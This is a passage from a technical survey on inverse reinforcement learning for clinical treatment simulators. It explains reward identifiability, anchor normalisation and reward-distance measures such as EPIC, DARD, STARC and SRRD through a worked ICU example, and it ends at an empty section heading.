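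An expert who makes random errors reveals more, provided that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. Under maximum-entropy IRL, with temperature $\tau$, the odds of treating in the example satisfy

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{treat} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{wait} \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,\text{treat}) - Q(s,\text{wait})}{\tau}.$$

The difference in $Q$ is 0.4 under A and B and −0.9 under C. At a temperature of 1, the clinician would treat about 60% of the time under A or B and 29% under C. Enough records would therefore rule out C, but no number of records could distinguish A from B.

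Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits such an expert. If the reward depends on the current state and treatment, it must have the form

$$R(s,a) = \tau \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where the researcher can choose any function $v$ of the state. Each choice gives exactly one reward, and $v(s)$ is then the value of being in state $s$ under that reward. The records determine the first term. The other two are a form of potential shaping, and the records do not determine them at all.

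Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ treatments, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The expert's policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state have to sum to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. For a table the size of ICU-Sepsis, the reward has 17,900 entries, and the policy leaves 716 numbers undetermined, one per state.

Some methods rely on an unstated assumption about which reward functions count as the same. Cao and colleagues note that a common maximum-entropy formula, which makes the probability of a whole patient course depend on its summed reward, amounts to treating $v$ as constant. This in effect assumes that the expert doesn't look ahead, which is implausible for an intensivist.

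### The scale of the reward

Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts's group prove that if an expert errs at random, redistribution and shaping are the only changes to the reward that its behavior cannot rule out. This excludes positive scaling, but the theorem holds for a fixed temperature. Multiplying both the reward and the temperature by 5 leaves every probability unchanged, so the expert's errors reveal the size of the reward only relative to the temperature. Hao and colleagues set the temperature to 1, so they measure the reward in units of temperature.

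This convention can go wrong when a researcher also fixes part of the reward. Suppose clinicians follow reward A with a temperature of 0.2. The log-odds of treating are 0.4/0.2 = 2, so they treat about 88% of the time. A researcher assumes a temperature of 1 and gives a stable patient a value of 1 point. Treating raises the chance of stability by 0.6, so the treatment cost $c$ must satisfy 0.6 − $c$ = 2, which gives $c$ = −1.4. The researcher would report that clinicians value treatment for its own sake, although its true cost is 0.2. If the researcher let both weights vary, 5 points for stability and a cost of 1 would fit the data and have the correct ratio, but many pairs with different ratios would fit equally well.

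### Demonstrations from a second ward

Records from a place where treatment works differently can determine the ratio. Suppose the researcher knows that the reward is $b$ points for a stable next state minus $c$ points for treating. In the original ward, the log-odds of treating are $(0.6b - c)/\tau$. In a second ward, treating leads to stability with probability 0.5 and waiting with probability 0.4, so the log-odds are $(0.1b - c)/\tau$. If the clinicians in both wards follow reward A at a temperature of 1, the observed log-odds are 0.4 and −0.1. Solving the two equations gives $b/\tau = 1$ and $c/\tau = 0.2$, which match reward A.

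A second ward with sicker patients would not be enough on its own. If treatment worked there with probability 0.7 and waiting worked with probability 0.1, the benefit of treatment would still be 0.6, so the second equation would repeat the first.

Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that depend on the current state and treatment. If two experts share a reward but face sufficiently different dynamics, or discount the future differently, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must also be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies do not become large errors in the reward. If the second ward's treatment benefit were 0.55 instead of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in one of the log-odds would shift the estimate of $b/\tau$ by 1, which is as large as the true value.

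Data from a single ward can be enough to identify the reward if the episode has a fixed end. Cao and colleagues show that a reward that doesn't change over time can be determined up to a constant when the final reward is known and treatments affect the patient's course in enough different ways. Clinicians have little future left to consider near the end, so comparing their early and late decisions separates immediate rewards from later ones. This helps only if the researcher knows that the clinicians worked to that deadline.

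### Using an anchor to pick one reward

Researchers often want a single reward function, and they can get one by fixing part of it in advance. Economists have long done this in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe how people make repeated choices with later consequences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that these models and maximum-entropy IRL reduce to the same equations.

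Researchers usually use an anchor action, a treatment whose reward they assume they know in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the idea to a model of when a bus operator replaces an engine, where the price of a new engine is known. *Deep PQR* (2020) introduced anchor actions to IRL with neural networks.

The calculation has two steps. Suppose that the anchor $a_0$ earns zero and the temperature is 1. The value of each state then satisfies

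$$V(s) = -\ln \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_0)\, V(s'),$$

which contains no unknown reward and has a single solution. The reward of every other treatment follows from Cao and colleagues' formula with $v = V$. In the example, the clinician waits 40% of the time. With waiting as the anchor, $V$ is 0.913/(1 − 0.9) = 9.13 in both states, and the reward for treating is −0.513 + 9.13 − 0.9 × 9.13 = 0.4.

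*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) generalises the anchor by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. For instance, requiring the rewards to sum to zero gives 0.2 for treating and −0.2 for waiting. An experimenter with a simulator should apply the same rule to the true reward before comparing it with the learned one. Otherwise, a difference caused only by the anchor will be counted as an error in the learned reward.

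*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) likewise says that the optimal policy is the same whichever anchor the researcher picks. Any anchor is therefore good enough for imitating clinicians in the same ward, but a false one can ruin an audit. Suppose the true reward gives 1 point whenever the patient is currently stable, minus 0.2 for treating. Waiting is then worth 1 when the patient is stable and 0 when the patient is unstable. If the researcher anchors both at zero, the method returns 0 for waiting and 0.34 for treating in both states. This reward predicts the clinicians' decisions perfectly, but it does not depend on whether the patient is stable, and it rewards treatment instead of penalizing it.

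### Scoring rewards by how well they fit

An alternative is to keep all the candidates. The feasible set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. It is usually infinite, so no program can list it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, also prove that learning it can require at least one observation of the expert in every state, even when the reward is a simple weighted sum of features. They propose testing one reward at a time, using the score

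$$\bar{C}(r) = J^{*}(r) - J^{E}(r),$$

where $J^{*}(r)$ is the best total available under reward $r$ and $J^{E}(r)$ is the total that the expert earns under it. A lower score means a better fit, and rewards in the feasible set score zero.

In their example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. Two candidate rewards both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Neither is in the feasible set, because the cake has the highest reward in both. The first candidate's score is 0.01 and the second's is 1, so the score reflects that the first is nearly right.

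For a clinician who always treats, rewards A and B both score 0 and reward C scores 2 − (−7) = 9. The score depends on the scale of the reward, so Lazzati and colleagues confine rewards to values between −1 and 1. To allow for imperfect experts, they have the researcher state a range for how far the expert falls short of the optimum, and the score measures how far the shortfall under $r$ lies outside that range. A clinician who follows A but treats only 60% of the time falls short by about 1.6 points, so A would score 0 with a range from 0 to 2.

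A program can then accept or reject each reward by comparing its score with a threshold. This suits hand-written candidates, such as the three hypotension rewards of Zhang and colleagues. But a good score is weak evidence that a reward is correct. A reward of zero everywhere gets a perfect score, because no policy can beat the expert under it. Lazzati and colleagues also show that swapping the values of the cake and the soup in their 0.99 candidate leaves its score unchanged, although the best choice moves from cake to soup. They consider this appropriate, since the expert's choice of a muffin carries no information about the other two. In the batch setting, the records cover only some treatments, so the best total $J^{*}(r)$ is uncertain. Lazzati and colleagues therefore use a more cautious version of the score, with guarantees only for problems small enough to list every state.

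### Why new dynamics can break the equivalence

Rewards A and D are equivalent in the original ward but not in the second, where treating leads to stability with probability 0.5 and waiting with probability 0.4. There, reward A gives an average of 0.3 per step for treating and 0.4 for waiting, so it recommends waiting. D still recommends treating, because its values of 0.6 for treating and 0.2 for waiting are based on the original ward's success rates. Reward B stays equivalent to A because the shaping proof holds for any dynamics. However, the proof depends on B using the correct discount factor. If the researcher lowered the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 without recalculating B, B would in effect add an extra 0.8 points for every stable next state.

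Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that a reward equivalent to the true one under one set of dynamics can have any average under another, for every state and treatment where the dynamics differ. This holds for any true reward and any two sets of dynamics. A method that cannot distinguish between equivalent rewards therefore gives no guarantees about those treatments in the new setting.

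The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting the reward to the current state and treatment removes redistribution, but the problem remains because the shaping terms in Cao and colleagues' formula contain the dynamics $T$. For example, the falsely anchored reward gives 0 for waiting and 0.34 for treating, so treating is still optimal under it in the second ward. Under the true reward behind it, treating in that ward is 0.11 points worse than waiting, since the penalty for treating is 0.2 and the discounted gain from stability is only 0.09. Hao and colleagues, who moved learned rewards between versions of a sepsis simulator, therefore define the reward to be transferred only after fixing its anchor.

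For a simulated test, *STARC* recommends judging equivalence under the dynamics in which the learned reward will be used. An experimenter with a simulator can do this directly, and can also change the dynamics to see whether the learned and true rewards still agree. The dynamics would change in a similar way if a reward learned at Beth Israel Deaconess were used in another hospital, but there would be no true reward to compare it with.

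## How is the distance between the learned and the true reward measured?

A useful distance should be zero between rewards that rank treatment policies in the same order and large between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. The example of the stable-or-unstable patient can be used to test this. Reward A is the true reward, which subtracts 0.2 points for each treatment. Reward B is A with potential shaping added, and reward C is A with the treatment penalty raised to 1.5 points. Policies rank in the same order under A and B. The order reverses under C, because each treatment raises the discounted total by 0.4 points under A but lowers it by 0.9 under C.

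### Weight error, rescaled difference and correlation

If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, the experimenter can subtract the weights. A gives a stable next state a weight of 1 and treatment a weight of −0.2. C has weights of 1 and −1.5, so its total error is 1.3. B has a third feature, the current state, and its weights are 2.8, −0.2 and −2. Its total error is 3.8, almost three times C's, although B is harmless.

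Weight error also depends on units. Recording blood pressure in kilopascals instead of millimetres of mercury multiplies its weight by 7.5 and changes nothing else. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other produces a large weight error but hardly changes any patient's total reward. That error may matter to an auditor, but probably not to someone who only wants a good treatment policy.

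Comparing the rewards' values avoids the problem of units, but the mean absolute difference made C look closer to A than the harmless B. Rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1 removes differences of scale and added constants. The mean absolute differences from A over the eight possible transitions (each a state, a treatment and the next state) then become 0.20 for B and 0.22 for C. Rescaling does not remove the shaping, however, and it lets the most extreme values set the scale. In a tumour model with a penalty of 100 for uncontrolled growth, it would squeeze the everyday trade-offs between drug dose and tumour size into a tiny part of the range.

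Correlation is less sensitive to a single extreme value, though not immune to it. The Pearson correlation $\rho$ is 1 when one reward is a rising straight-line function of the other and −1 when it is a falling one. The Pearson distance turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

$$D_\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

With the eight transitions weighted equally, B's correlation with A is 0.81 and C's is 0.71, which gives Pearson distances of about 0.31 and 0.38. This order is correct, but only by luck. If the potential of a stable state were −2 instead of 2, the shaped reward B would still be equivalent to A, but its distance would be 0.82.

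### EPIC

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) removed shaping before taking the correlation. They called their distance EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and believed it was the first way to measure a reward's quality without training a policy on it.

The first step puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

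Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is a treatment, all drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses. The three added terms are the average rewards for transitions that start in the next state, transitions that start in the current state, and all transitions. If the potential of the current state rises by one point, both $R(s,a,s')$ and the average for the current state fall by one point. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The next state's potential cancels in the same way, and the last term cancels any remaining constant.

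In the example, let both states and both treatments be equally likely. The average of B is −0.7 for transitions from the stable state, 1.3 for transitions from the unstable state and 0.3 overall. When a stable patient receives treatment and becomes unstable, the standard form of B is

$$-2.2 + 0.9 \times 1.3 + 0.7 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = -0.6.$$

All three averages of A are 0.4, so its standard form for the same transition is −0.2 + 0.36 − 0.4 − 0.36, which is also −0.6. The other seven transitions match as well.

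The second step computes the Pearson distance between the two standard forms over a coverage distribution, in which the researcher chooses how much weight each transition gets. With equal weights, EPIC gives 0 for B and about 0.38 for C. The distance for C is the same as its raw Pearson distance because neither A nor C depends on the current state, so the first step only adds a constant to each.

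Computing EPIC requires the discount factor and two rewards whose values the researcher can look up for any transition, but not the dynamics. Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning a distance that is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and may be zero between two different objects. If the true reward is slow to compute, the experimenter can fit a faster stand-in within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. By the triangle inequality, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most $\epsilon$ more than its distance from the stand-in.

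They also prove a bound on regret, the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the learned reward. With $R$ as the true reward and $\hat R$ as the learned one,

$$V_R(\pi_R) - V_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R),$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward. $K$ is a number large enough that $K$ times the coverage weight of any transition is at least the probability of that transition under either optimal policy, at any time step. The bound holds for any dynamics that satisfy this condition.

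The theorem's bound is very loose. If the patient in the example starts out stable, $K$ is 6.4, the root-mean-square size of A is 0.65, and the bound on the loss from following C is about 254 points. The actual loss is 4. The theorem would guarantee a loss below 4 points only if the EPIC distance were under 0.006. In a simulator the size of ICU-Sepsis, with 716 states and 25 treatments, the general limit on $K$ for equal weights is $716^2 \times 25$, or nearly 13 million. The theorem does establish that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but an experimenter can't use it to judge whether a distance of 0.1 is good enough.

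### Two baselines: NPEC and ERC

Gleave and colleagues had no established distances to compare EPIC with, so they built two. NPEC, for Nearest Point in Equivalence Class, searches all the rewards that scaling and shaping can produce from the first reward and finds the one closest to the second. It then divides by the result of the same search starting from a reward of zero:

$$D_{\text{NPEC}}(R_1,R_2) = \frac{\inf_{R' \equiv R_1} \lVert R' - R_2\rVert}{\inf_{Z' \equiv 0} \lVert Z' - R_2\rVert}.$$

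Here $\equiv$ means "equivalent to" and "inf" means the smallest value that the search can approach. With root-mean-square differences, NPEC gives 0 for B and 0.75 for C. Swapping the two rewards can change the result, so NPEC isn't a pseudometric. In larger problems the search has to be approximate. For two equivalent rewards in a simple task of moving along a line, the approximation gave 0.58 instead of 0. That set of comparisons took 31 hours with NPEC and less than two with EPIC. A rougher version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

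Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between patients' total discounted rewards under the two functions. It would be easy to compute from clinical records, but shaping changes a patient's total by an amount that depends on the starting state. If all patients start in the same state, the change is a constant and ERC between A and B is 0. If half start stable and half unstable, and treatment is random, ERC is 0.38. Gleave and colleagues show that, for any two rewards, a suitable potential can bring ERC arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Since patients arrive in intensive care in very different conditions, ERC is a poor choice for clinical simulators unless the experimenter groups patients by starting state.

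### DARD

EPIC draws its states independently, so many of the transitions it averages over could never happen. If the state includes age, EPIC will compute the reward for a patient who goes from 80 to 35 years old within an hour. A hand-written formula can handle such a transition, but a neural network trained on real transitions will return an arbitrary value, which then enters the averages.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, measured how much impossible transitions can distort EPIC distances. In a simulation where an agent steers between bouncing balls, they wrote a reward that equalled a shaped version of the true one on every possible transition and was random noise on impossible ones. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, although no policy could ever encounter the difference. They also trained a network to reproduce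 the shaped reward. Its EPIC distance was 0.69 when it was trained on actual transitions from the simulation, but 0.014 when it was trained on randomly paired states, the kind of transition EPIC uses.

Their remedy, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), changes where the states come from:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

$S'$ is now a state that could follow $s$ under treatment $A$, and $S''$ is one that could follow $s'$. The researcher then takes the Pearson distance as in EPIC. The network trained on real transitions had a DARD distance of 0.028. In the example, DARD gives the same 0 and 0.38 as EPIC, because random treatment leaves half the patients stable whichever state they start in.

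DARD needs a transition model, which can be the simulator's own dynamics or an estimate. In the bouncing-ball task, a learned model gave almost the same distances as the true one. In a robotic-arm task with transitions from an expert, the learned model underestimated one network's distance from the true reward, giving 0.14 instead of 0.18, because the rewards were sensitive to small errors in the states it predicted. An experimenter with a simulator can avoid this by using the true dynamics for the comparison, even if the IRL method did not have access to them.

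Short time steps can also make DARD unsuitable. Wulfe and colleagues found that it works poorly where all nearby transitions have nearly the same reward, because the remaining differences are mostly noise. A diabetes simulator with five-minute steps and a smooth reward for glucose would probably have this problem.

Skalse and colleagues raise more basic objections. The last term in the formula pairs $S'$ with $S''$, but $S''$ follows $s'$, not $S'$, so the formula can still include impossible transitions. Their counterexample has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the action, and two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy earns zero under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. They also point out that DARD comes with no regret bound, and that the standard form it gives a reward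 may not rank policies the same way as the original reward.

### STARC

EPIC and DARD are designed to remove differences in shaping and scale, but neither removes redistribution over next states. Reward D, the redistributed version of A, ranks policies the same way as A in the original ward, yet its EPIC distance from A is 0.77, twice the distance between C and A.

STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes all three. A member of the family works in three steps:

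1. Convert each reward to a standard form $c(R)$ that is the same for any two rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide by the size of the result, $n(c(R))$, to remove scale. A result of zero stays zero.
3. Measure the difference between the two results with an ordinary distance $m$.

For the first step, Skalse and colleagues offer Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big].$$

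$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ under a fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that treats at random. This value function acts as a potential and cancels any shaping, and averaging over the next state $S'$ cancels redistribution.

Under A, random treatment is worth 4 points from either state. The standard form is therefore 0.6 − 4 + 3.6 = 0.2 for treating and 0.2 − 4 + 3.6 = −0.2 for waiting. B and D give the same numbers. Under C, the standard form is −0.45 for treating and 0.45 for waiting. After division by size, C is the negative of A. If both the second and third steps use the root of the summed squares (the $L_2$ norm), the distance is 2, the largest possible. Halving it converts it to the scale of the Pearson distance, where it equals 1.

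The main results are two bounds. Suppose the learned reward ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. The true reward lost by switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ then satisfies

$$V_R(\pi_1) - V_R(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi V_R(\pi) - \min_\pi V_R(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R)$$

for some constant $U$. There is also a constant $L$, greater than zero, such that for some pair of policies the loss is at least $L$ times the same product. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Skalse and colleagues prove in addition that any pseudometric with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect a substantially better one. The constants depend on the environment, so here too a distance of 0.1 has no fixed meaning in lost reward.

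The theories of STARC and EPIC contradict each other on what the loss should be compared with. Suppose treatment has no effect and half the patients become stable either way. The true reward gives 1 point for a stable next state and subtracts 0.01 for treating. The learned reward adds 0.01 for treating. The EPIC distance between the two is only 0.01, while the STARC distance is the largest possible, because the policy that maximizes the learned reward is the worst one under the true reward. That policy earns 4.9 points, and the best one earns 5.

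Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss of 0.1 should count as total, because no choice of treatment could have gained more than 0.1. They are surely right for an audit, since a learned reward that treats a useless drug as a benefit has the main finding backwards. But EPIC's small number seems a more sensible description of how patients would fare.

STARC is harder to estimate in large or continuous problems. Skalse and colleagues tested estimation by random sampling on a simulated robotic arm. They obtained a distance of 0.90 instead of 0 for a shaped copy of the true reward, and 1.71 instead of 2 for the true reward with its sign reversed. They attributed the errors to noise, which can only increase a sum of absolute values. The estimates still ranked the five rewards correctly, so an experimenter could use such estimates to compare methods but not to claim that any one reward was nearly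 right.

### SRRD

The distances so far assume that the researcher can look up either reward on any transition, but sometimes a reward is known only for a sample of recorded steps. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that missing transitions can prevent EPIC from cancelling shaping. They took a problem with eight states, added random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times, and computed the standard form of one transition each time. With every transition available, the result never varied. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing. The shaping no longer cancelled because EPIC divided by the full number of transitions, including the missing ones.

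Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses a longer standard form. If $\bar R(X,Y)$ is the reward for moving from the states in $X$ to the states in $Y$, averaged over states and treatments, the standard form is

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = {} & R(s,a,s') + \gamma \bar R(s',S_1) - \bar R(s,S_2) - \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_4) \\ & + \gamma\big[\bar R(S_3,S_6) - \bar R(S_2,S_6)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \bar R(S_4,S_5)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

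$S_1$ contains the states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$ those that follow $s$, leaving out any that end the episode. $S_3$ contains the starting states of all sampled transitions, and $S_4$ the states that follow them. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the states that follow those in $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. The first three averages resemble those of DARD, except that the third covers the whole sample rather than just the neighbourhood of $s$ and $s'$. These three don't remove all the shaping, and the last four cancel the rest. Most of the averages use pairs of consecutive states, which a sample is likely to contain. The final step is again the Pearson distance. In the example, where nothing is missing, SRRD gives 0 for B and 0.38 for C.

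Nyanhongo and colleagues support SRRD with a theorem and experiments. The theorem puts an upper limit on the relative shaping error, which is the shaping left over after the first step compared with the size of the reward. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the limits are $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. However, the error is divided by the number of terms in the formula, so a longer formula gets a lower error even if it leaves the same amount of shaping. SRRD has eight terms, while the others have four.

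The experiments are more convincing. On two 20-by-20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled values separately from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer samples than DARD, and DARD generally needed fewer than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, fewer than 10% of all conceivable transitions occurred, and EPIC did little better than a plain correlation.

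They also used MIMIC-IV to test whether a program could identify the agent behind a reward by finding the most similar rewards with known agents. Some of the rewards were written by hand and others were learned by IRL. The program was right between 59.2% and 63.3% of the time with SRRD, depending on how they had obtained the rewards, and between 56.5% and 61.4% with EPIC. EPIC was slightly ahead for one of the three IRL methods. They left MIMIC-IV out of the sparsity experiment because it had too many states and treatments for them to calculate coverage. Since the identification test didn't measure distance from a true reward, the evidence that SRRD recovers a known distance comes entirely from the grids.

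### The example under every measure

The table gives the distances from A in the original ward, including those of reward D. NPEC uses root-mean-square differences, ERC assumes random treatment with half the patients starting stable, and the STARC figures are halved.

| Measure | B (shaped) | C (treatment cost too high) | D (redistributed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
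| Same, after rescaling to 0–1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Pearson distance | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| ERC | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| NPEC | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| EPIC, DARD and SRRD | 0 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| STARC | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only STARC gives a distance of zero for both rewards that rank policies correctly, but its distances apply to this ward alone. In the second ward, where treatment helps less, waiting is the best action under A and C, while treating is still best under D. The STARC distances there are 0 for B and C and 1 for D.

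EPIC gives the same distances in both wards if the researcher keeps the same weights, because its formula doesn't use the dynamics. Its distance of 0.77 for D looked like an error in the first ward but fairly indicates a problem in the second. STARC's distance of 0 for C in the second ward is correct about policies, but C still overstates the treatment penalty by a factor of more than seven.

### How the choice of transitions changes the result

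Every measure based on correlation depends on how much weight each transition gets. The example weights them equally, but a researcher might prefer to take the transitions from the simulated records. If the clinicians in those records treat half the time, the EPIC distance between A and C rises from 0.38 to 0.61, because treated patients usually become stable and the eight transitions therefore occur in unequal numbers. The distance is 0.33 if the clinicians treat 95% of the time and 0.16 if they treat 99% of the time. If they always treat, it is 0, because A and C then differ by the same 1.3 points on every transition in the data.

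The learned reward is the same in all these calculations. Its error concerns the choice between treating and waiting, and the records contain fewer and fewer examples of waiting. A good expert in a simulator also produces records with few waits, as do clinicians who follow a protocol.

Gleave and colleagues constructed a reward to exploit this weakness. In a maze, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. They computed the EPIC distance with transitions from three sources. An expert's transitions gave 0.00005, the same as they measured between the true reward and itself. A policy that moved at random gave 0.017. A mixture of the two policies gave 0.40 because it often got past the wall and then wandered, reaching the remote spot more often than either policy alone.

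The source of transitions mattered less for ordinary learned rewards. EPIC distances for four of them changed by less than a factor of two across the three sources, and their order stayed the same. NPEC was much more sensitive. With random transitions, its distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for one learned reward as for another, but with expert transitions it was only twice as large. The corresponding ratios for ERC were 22 and 1.5.

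Gleave and colleagues recommend spreading the weight broadly over plausible transitions. If it were spread over every conceivable transition, much of it would fall on changes that no patient could undergo. In a clinical simulator, the experimenter could combine treatment courses from the expert, from random treatment, and from the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. That policy matters because, if the learned reward is wrong, it will steer patients towards the transitions that the reward overvalues.

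The weights affect STARC less in this example. C is the exact negative of A after the first two steps, so the distance is 1 however rarely the clinicians wait. But computing STARC requires the effects of waiting, which may be estimated from the same sparse records. If the records contain three decisions to wait, there is about a 10% chance that at least two of the three patients become stable. The researcher would then estimate that waiting works at least two thirds of the time, waiting would appear to be the best choice under A, and the distance between A and C would drop from 1 to 0.

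When a simulator is fitted to patient records, a reward distance computed in it can depend on dynamics that nobody observed. A STARC distance computed in ICU-Sepsis, for example, would be exact for the simulator, but the simulator uses averages to fill in the effects of rare treatments.

Since the experimenter controls the simulator, it is worth computing the distance both on transitions like those in the demonstrations and on a broader mixture of transitions. If the learned reward is close to the true reward on the first set but far from it on the second, it has fitted the recorded decisions without capturing the trade-offs behind them.

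### Which measure suits which test

| Measure | Removes | Needs | Proven link to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error | nothing | the same features in both rewards | none |
| Rescaled difference, Pearson distance | scale, constants | values on the chosen transitions | none |
| EPIC | scale, constants, shaping | values on any transition | upper bound, relative to the size of the reward |
| DARD | scale, constants, shaping | values near real transitions, a transition model | none |
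| STARC | scale, constants, shaping, redistribution | dynamics, values of states under a fixed policy | upper and lower bounds, relative to what policies can gain or lose |
| SRRD | scale, constants, shaping | a sample of values on recorded transitions | upper bound |

In an audit, the weights themselves are the result, so the experimenter should report the weight errors, after putting the features in comparable units and applying the same anchor and scale to both rewards. A STARC distance alone is not enough, because it can be zero when the treatment penalty is badly wrong. EPIC is also useful, because it detects such an error whether or not the error changes the best policy in the simulated ward.

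If the learned reward will be the goal for a new treatment policy, STARC is the most suitable measure, as long as the experimenter uses the dynamics of the place where the policy will run. It also takes little compute in a simulator with a few hundred states. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing state values takes repeated passes through the problem, much like the policy training that direct comparison was supposed to avoid. This objection is valid for large continuous simulators, where the sampled estimates were also poor.

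When the learned reward is a neural network, the appropriate distance is DARD, or STARC with state values estimated on realistic transitions, because the network's outputs on impossible transitions are meaningless. SRRD is for rewards whose values are available only for recorded steps. This is rare in a simulated test, where the experimenter has both the true and the learned formulas, and more common when comparing rewards that other groups have published as data. An imitator needs none of these distances, because action matching on new simulated patients tests its predictions directly.

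## Does a reward close to the truth lead to good treatment?

A reward distance compares two reward functions without simulating any treatment. To see how patients would fare, the experimenter can find the best policy for the learned reward, run it on simulated patients and add up the true reward it earns. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it to the earliest work on IRL.

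### Scores based on the resulting policy

The true return of a learned reward $\hat R$ is $V_R(\pi_{\hat R})$, the discounted total that its best policy earns under the true reward $R$. Regret, which the EPIC theorem bounds, is how far this return falls below the highest possible one, $V_R(\pi_R)$. In the example of the stable-or-unstable patient, the true return is 6.0 for reward B and 2.0 for reward C, so regret is 0 for B and 4.0 for C. Regret is in the units of the reward, so researchers who compare several environments often divide it by the gap between the true returns of the best and worst policies. C's regret then becomes 1, the maximum, because its best policy, always waiting, is the worst policy under A.

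Many IRL papers report this shortfall as the expected value difference, where "expected" means averaged over patients' starting states and later courses. Researchers can also measure the difference from the expert's own return, which gives a different answer if the expert is imperfect. For example, a clinician who follows A but treats only 60% of the time earns 4.4 points. Relative to that return, the value difference is 2.4 for C and −1.6 for B. B's value is negative because its policy does better than the clinician.

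The remaining score is agreement with the simulated expert's actions, which is action matching applied to simulated patients.

| Learned reward | True return | Regret | Value difference from the 60% clinician | Agreement with a clinician who always treats | Agreement with the 60% clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6.0 | 0 | −1.6 | 100% | 60% |
| C | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0% | 40% |

Agreement is the only one of these scores that doesn't need the true reward, but it can be misleading. The best possible policy disagrees with 40% of the second clinician's decisions, so improving on them lowers its score. Agreement also counts every mismatch equally. This doesn't matter in this ward, where each decision to wait loses the same 0.4 points, but in a sepsis simulator, a policy could match the expert 99% of the time and still have a high regret if the other 1% were decisions to withhold antibiotics.

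### A poor score may come from the training algorithm

The definition of regret assumes that the experimenter can find the best policy for each reward. In a large simulator, the training algorithm may fail to find that policy, and the regret this causes is then wrongly attributed to the reward.

Wulfe and colleagues ran into this problem in their bouncing-ball task, where the agent receives the true reward only when it gets close to its goal. Policies trained on the true reward averaged a return of 9.6. Policies trained on a shaped version, which also rewards progress towards the goal, averaged 12.0 when scored with the true reward. The two rewards have the same best policy, so the difference must come from the training. If the experimenter took 9.6 as the best achievable return, the shaped reward would have a regret of −2.4. True regret can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign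 that training on the true reward didn't find the best policy.

The same thing happened in one of the mazes that Gleave and colleagues used. A reward learned from preferences produced a better average return than the true reward did (−5.04 against −6.59), and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

In a simulator the size of ICU-Sepsis, the experimenter can avoid the problem by computing the best policies exactly. This isn't possible in Luo's chemotherapy simulator, where the choice of training algorithm changed the return by up to a factor of four, which could easily hide the difference between a good learned reward and a bad one. The experimenter should therefore also train policies on the true reward, with the same algorithm, budget and several random seeds, and report their returns alongside those of the policies trained on the learned reward.

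### A good score may hold in one environment only

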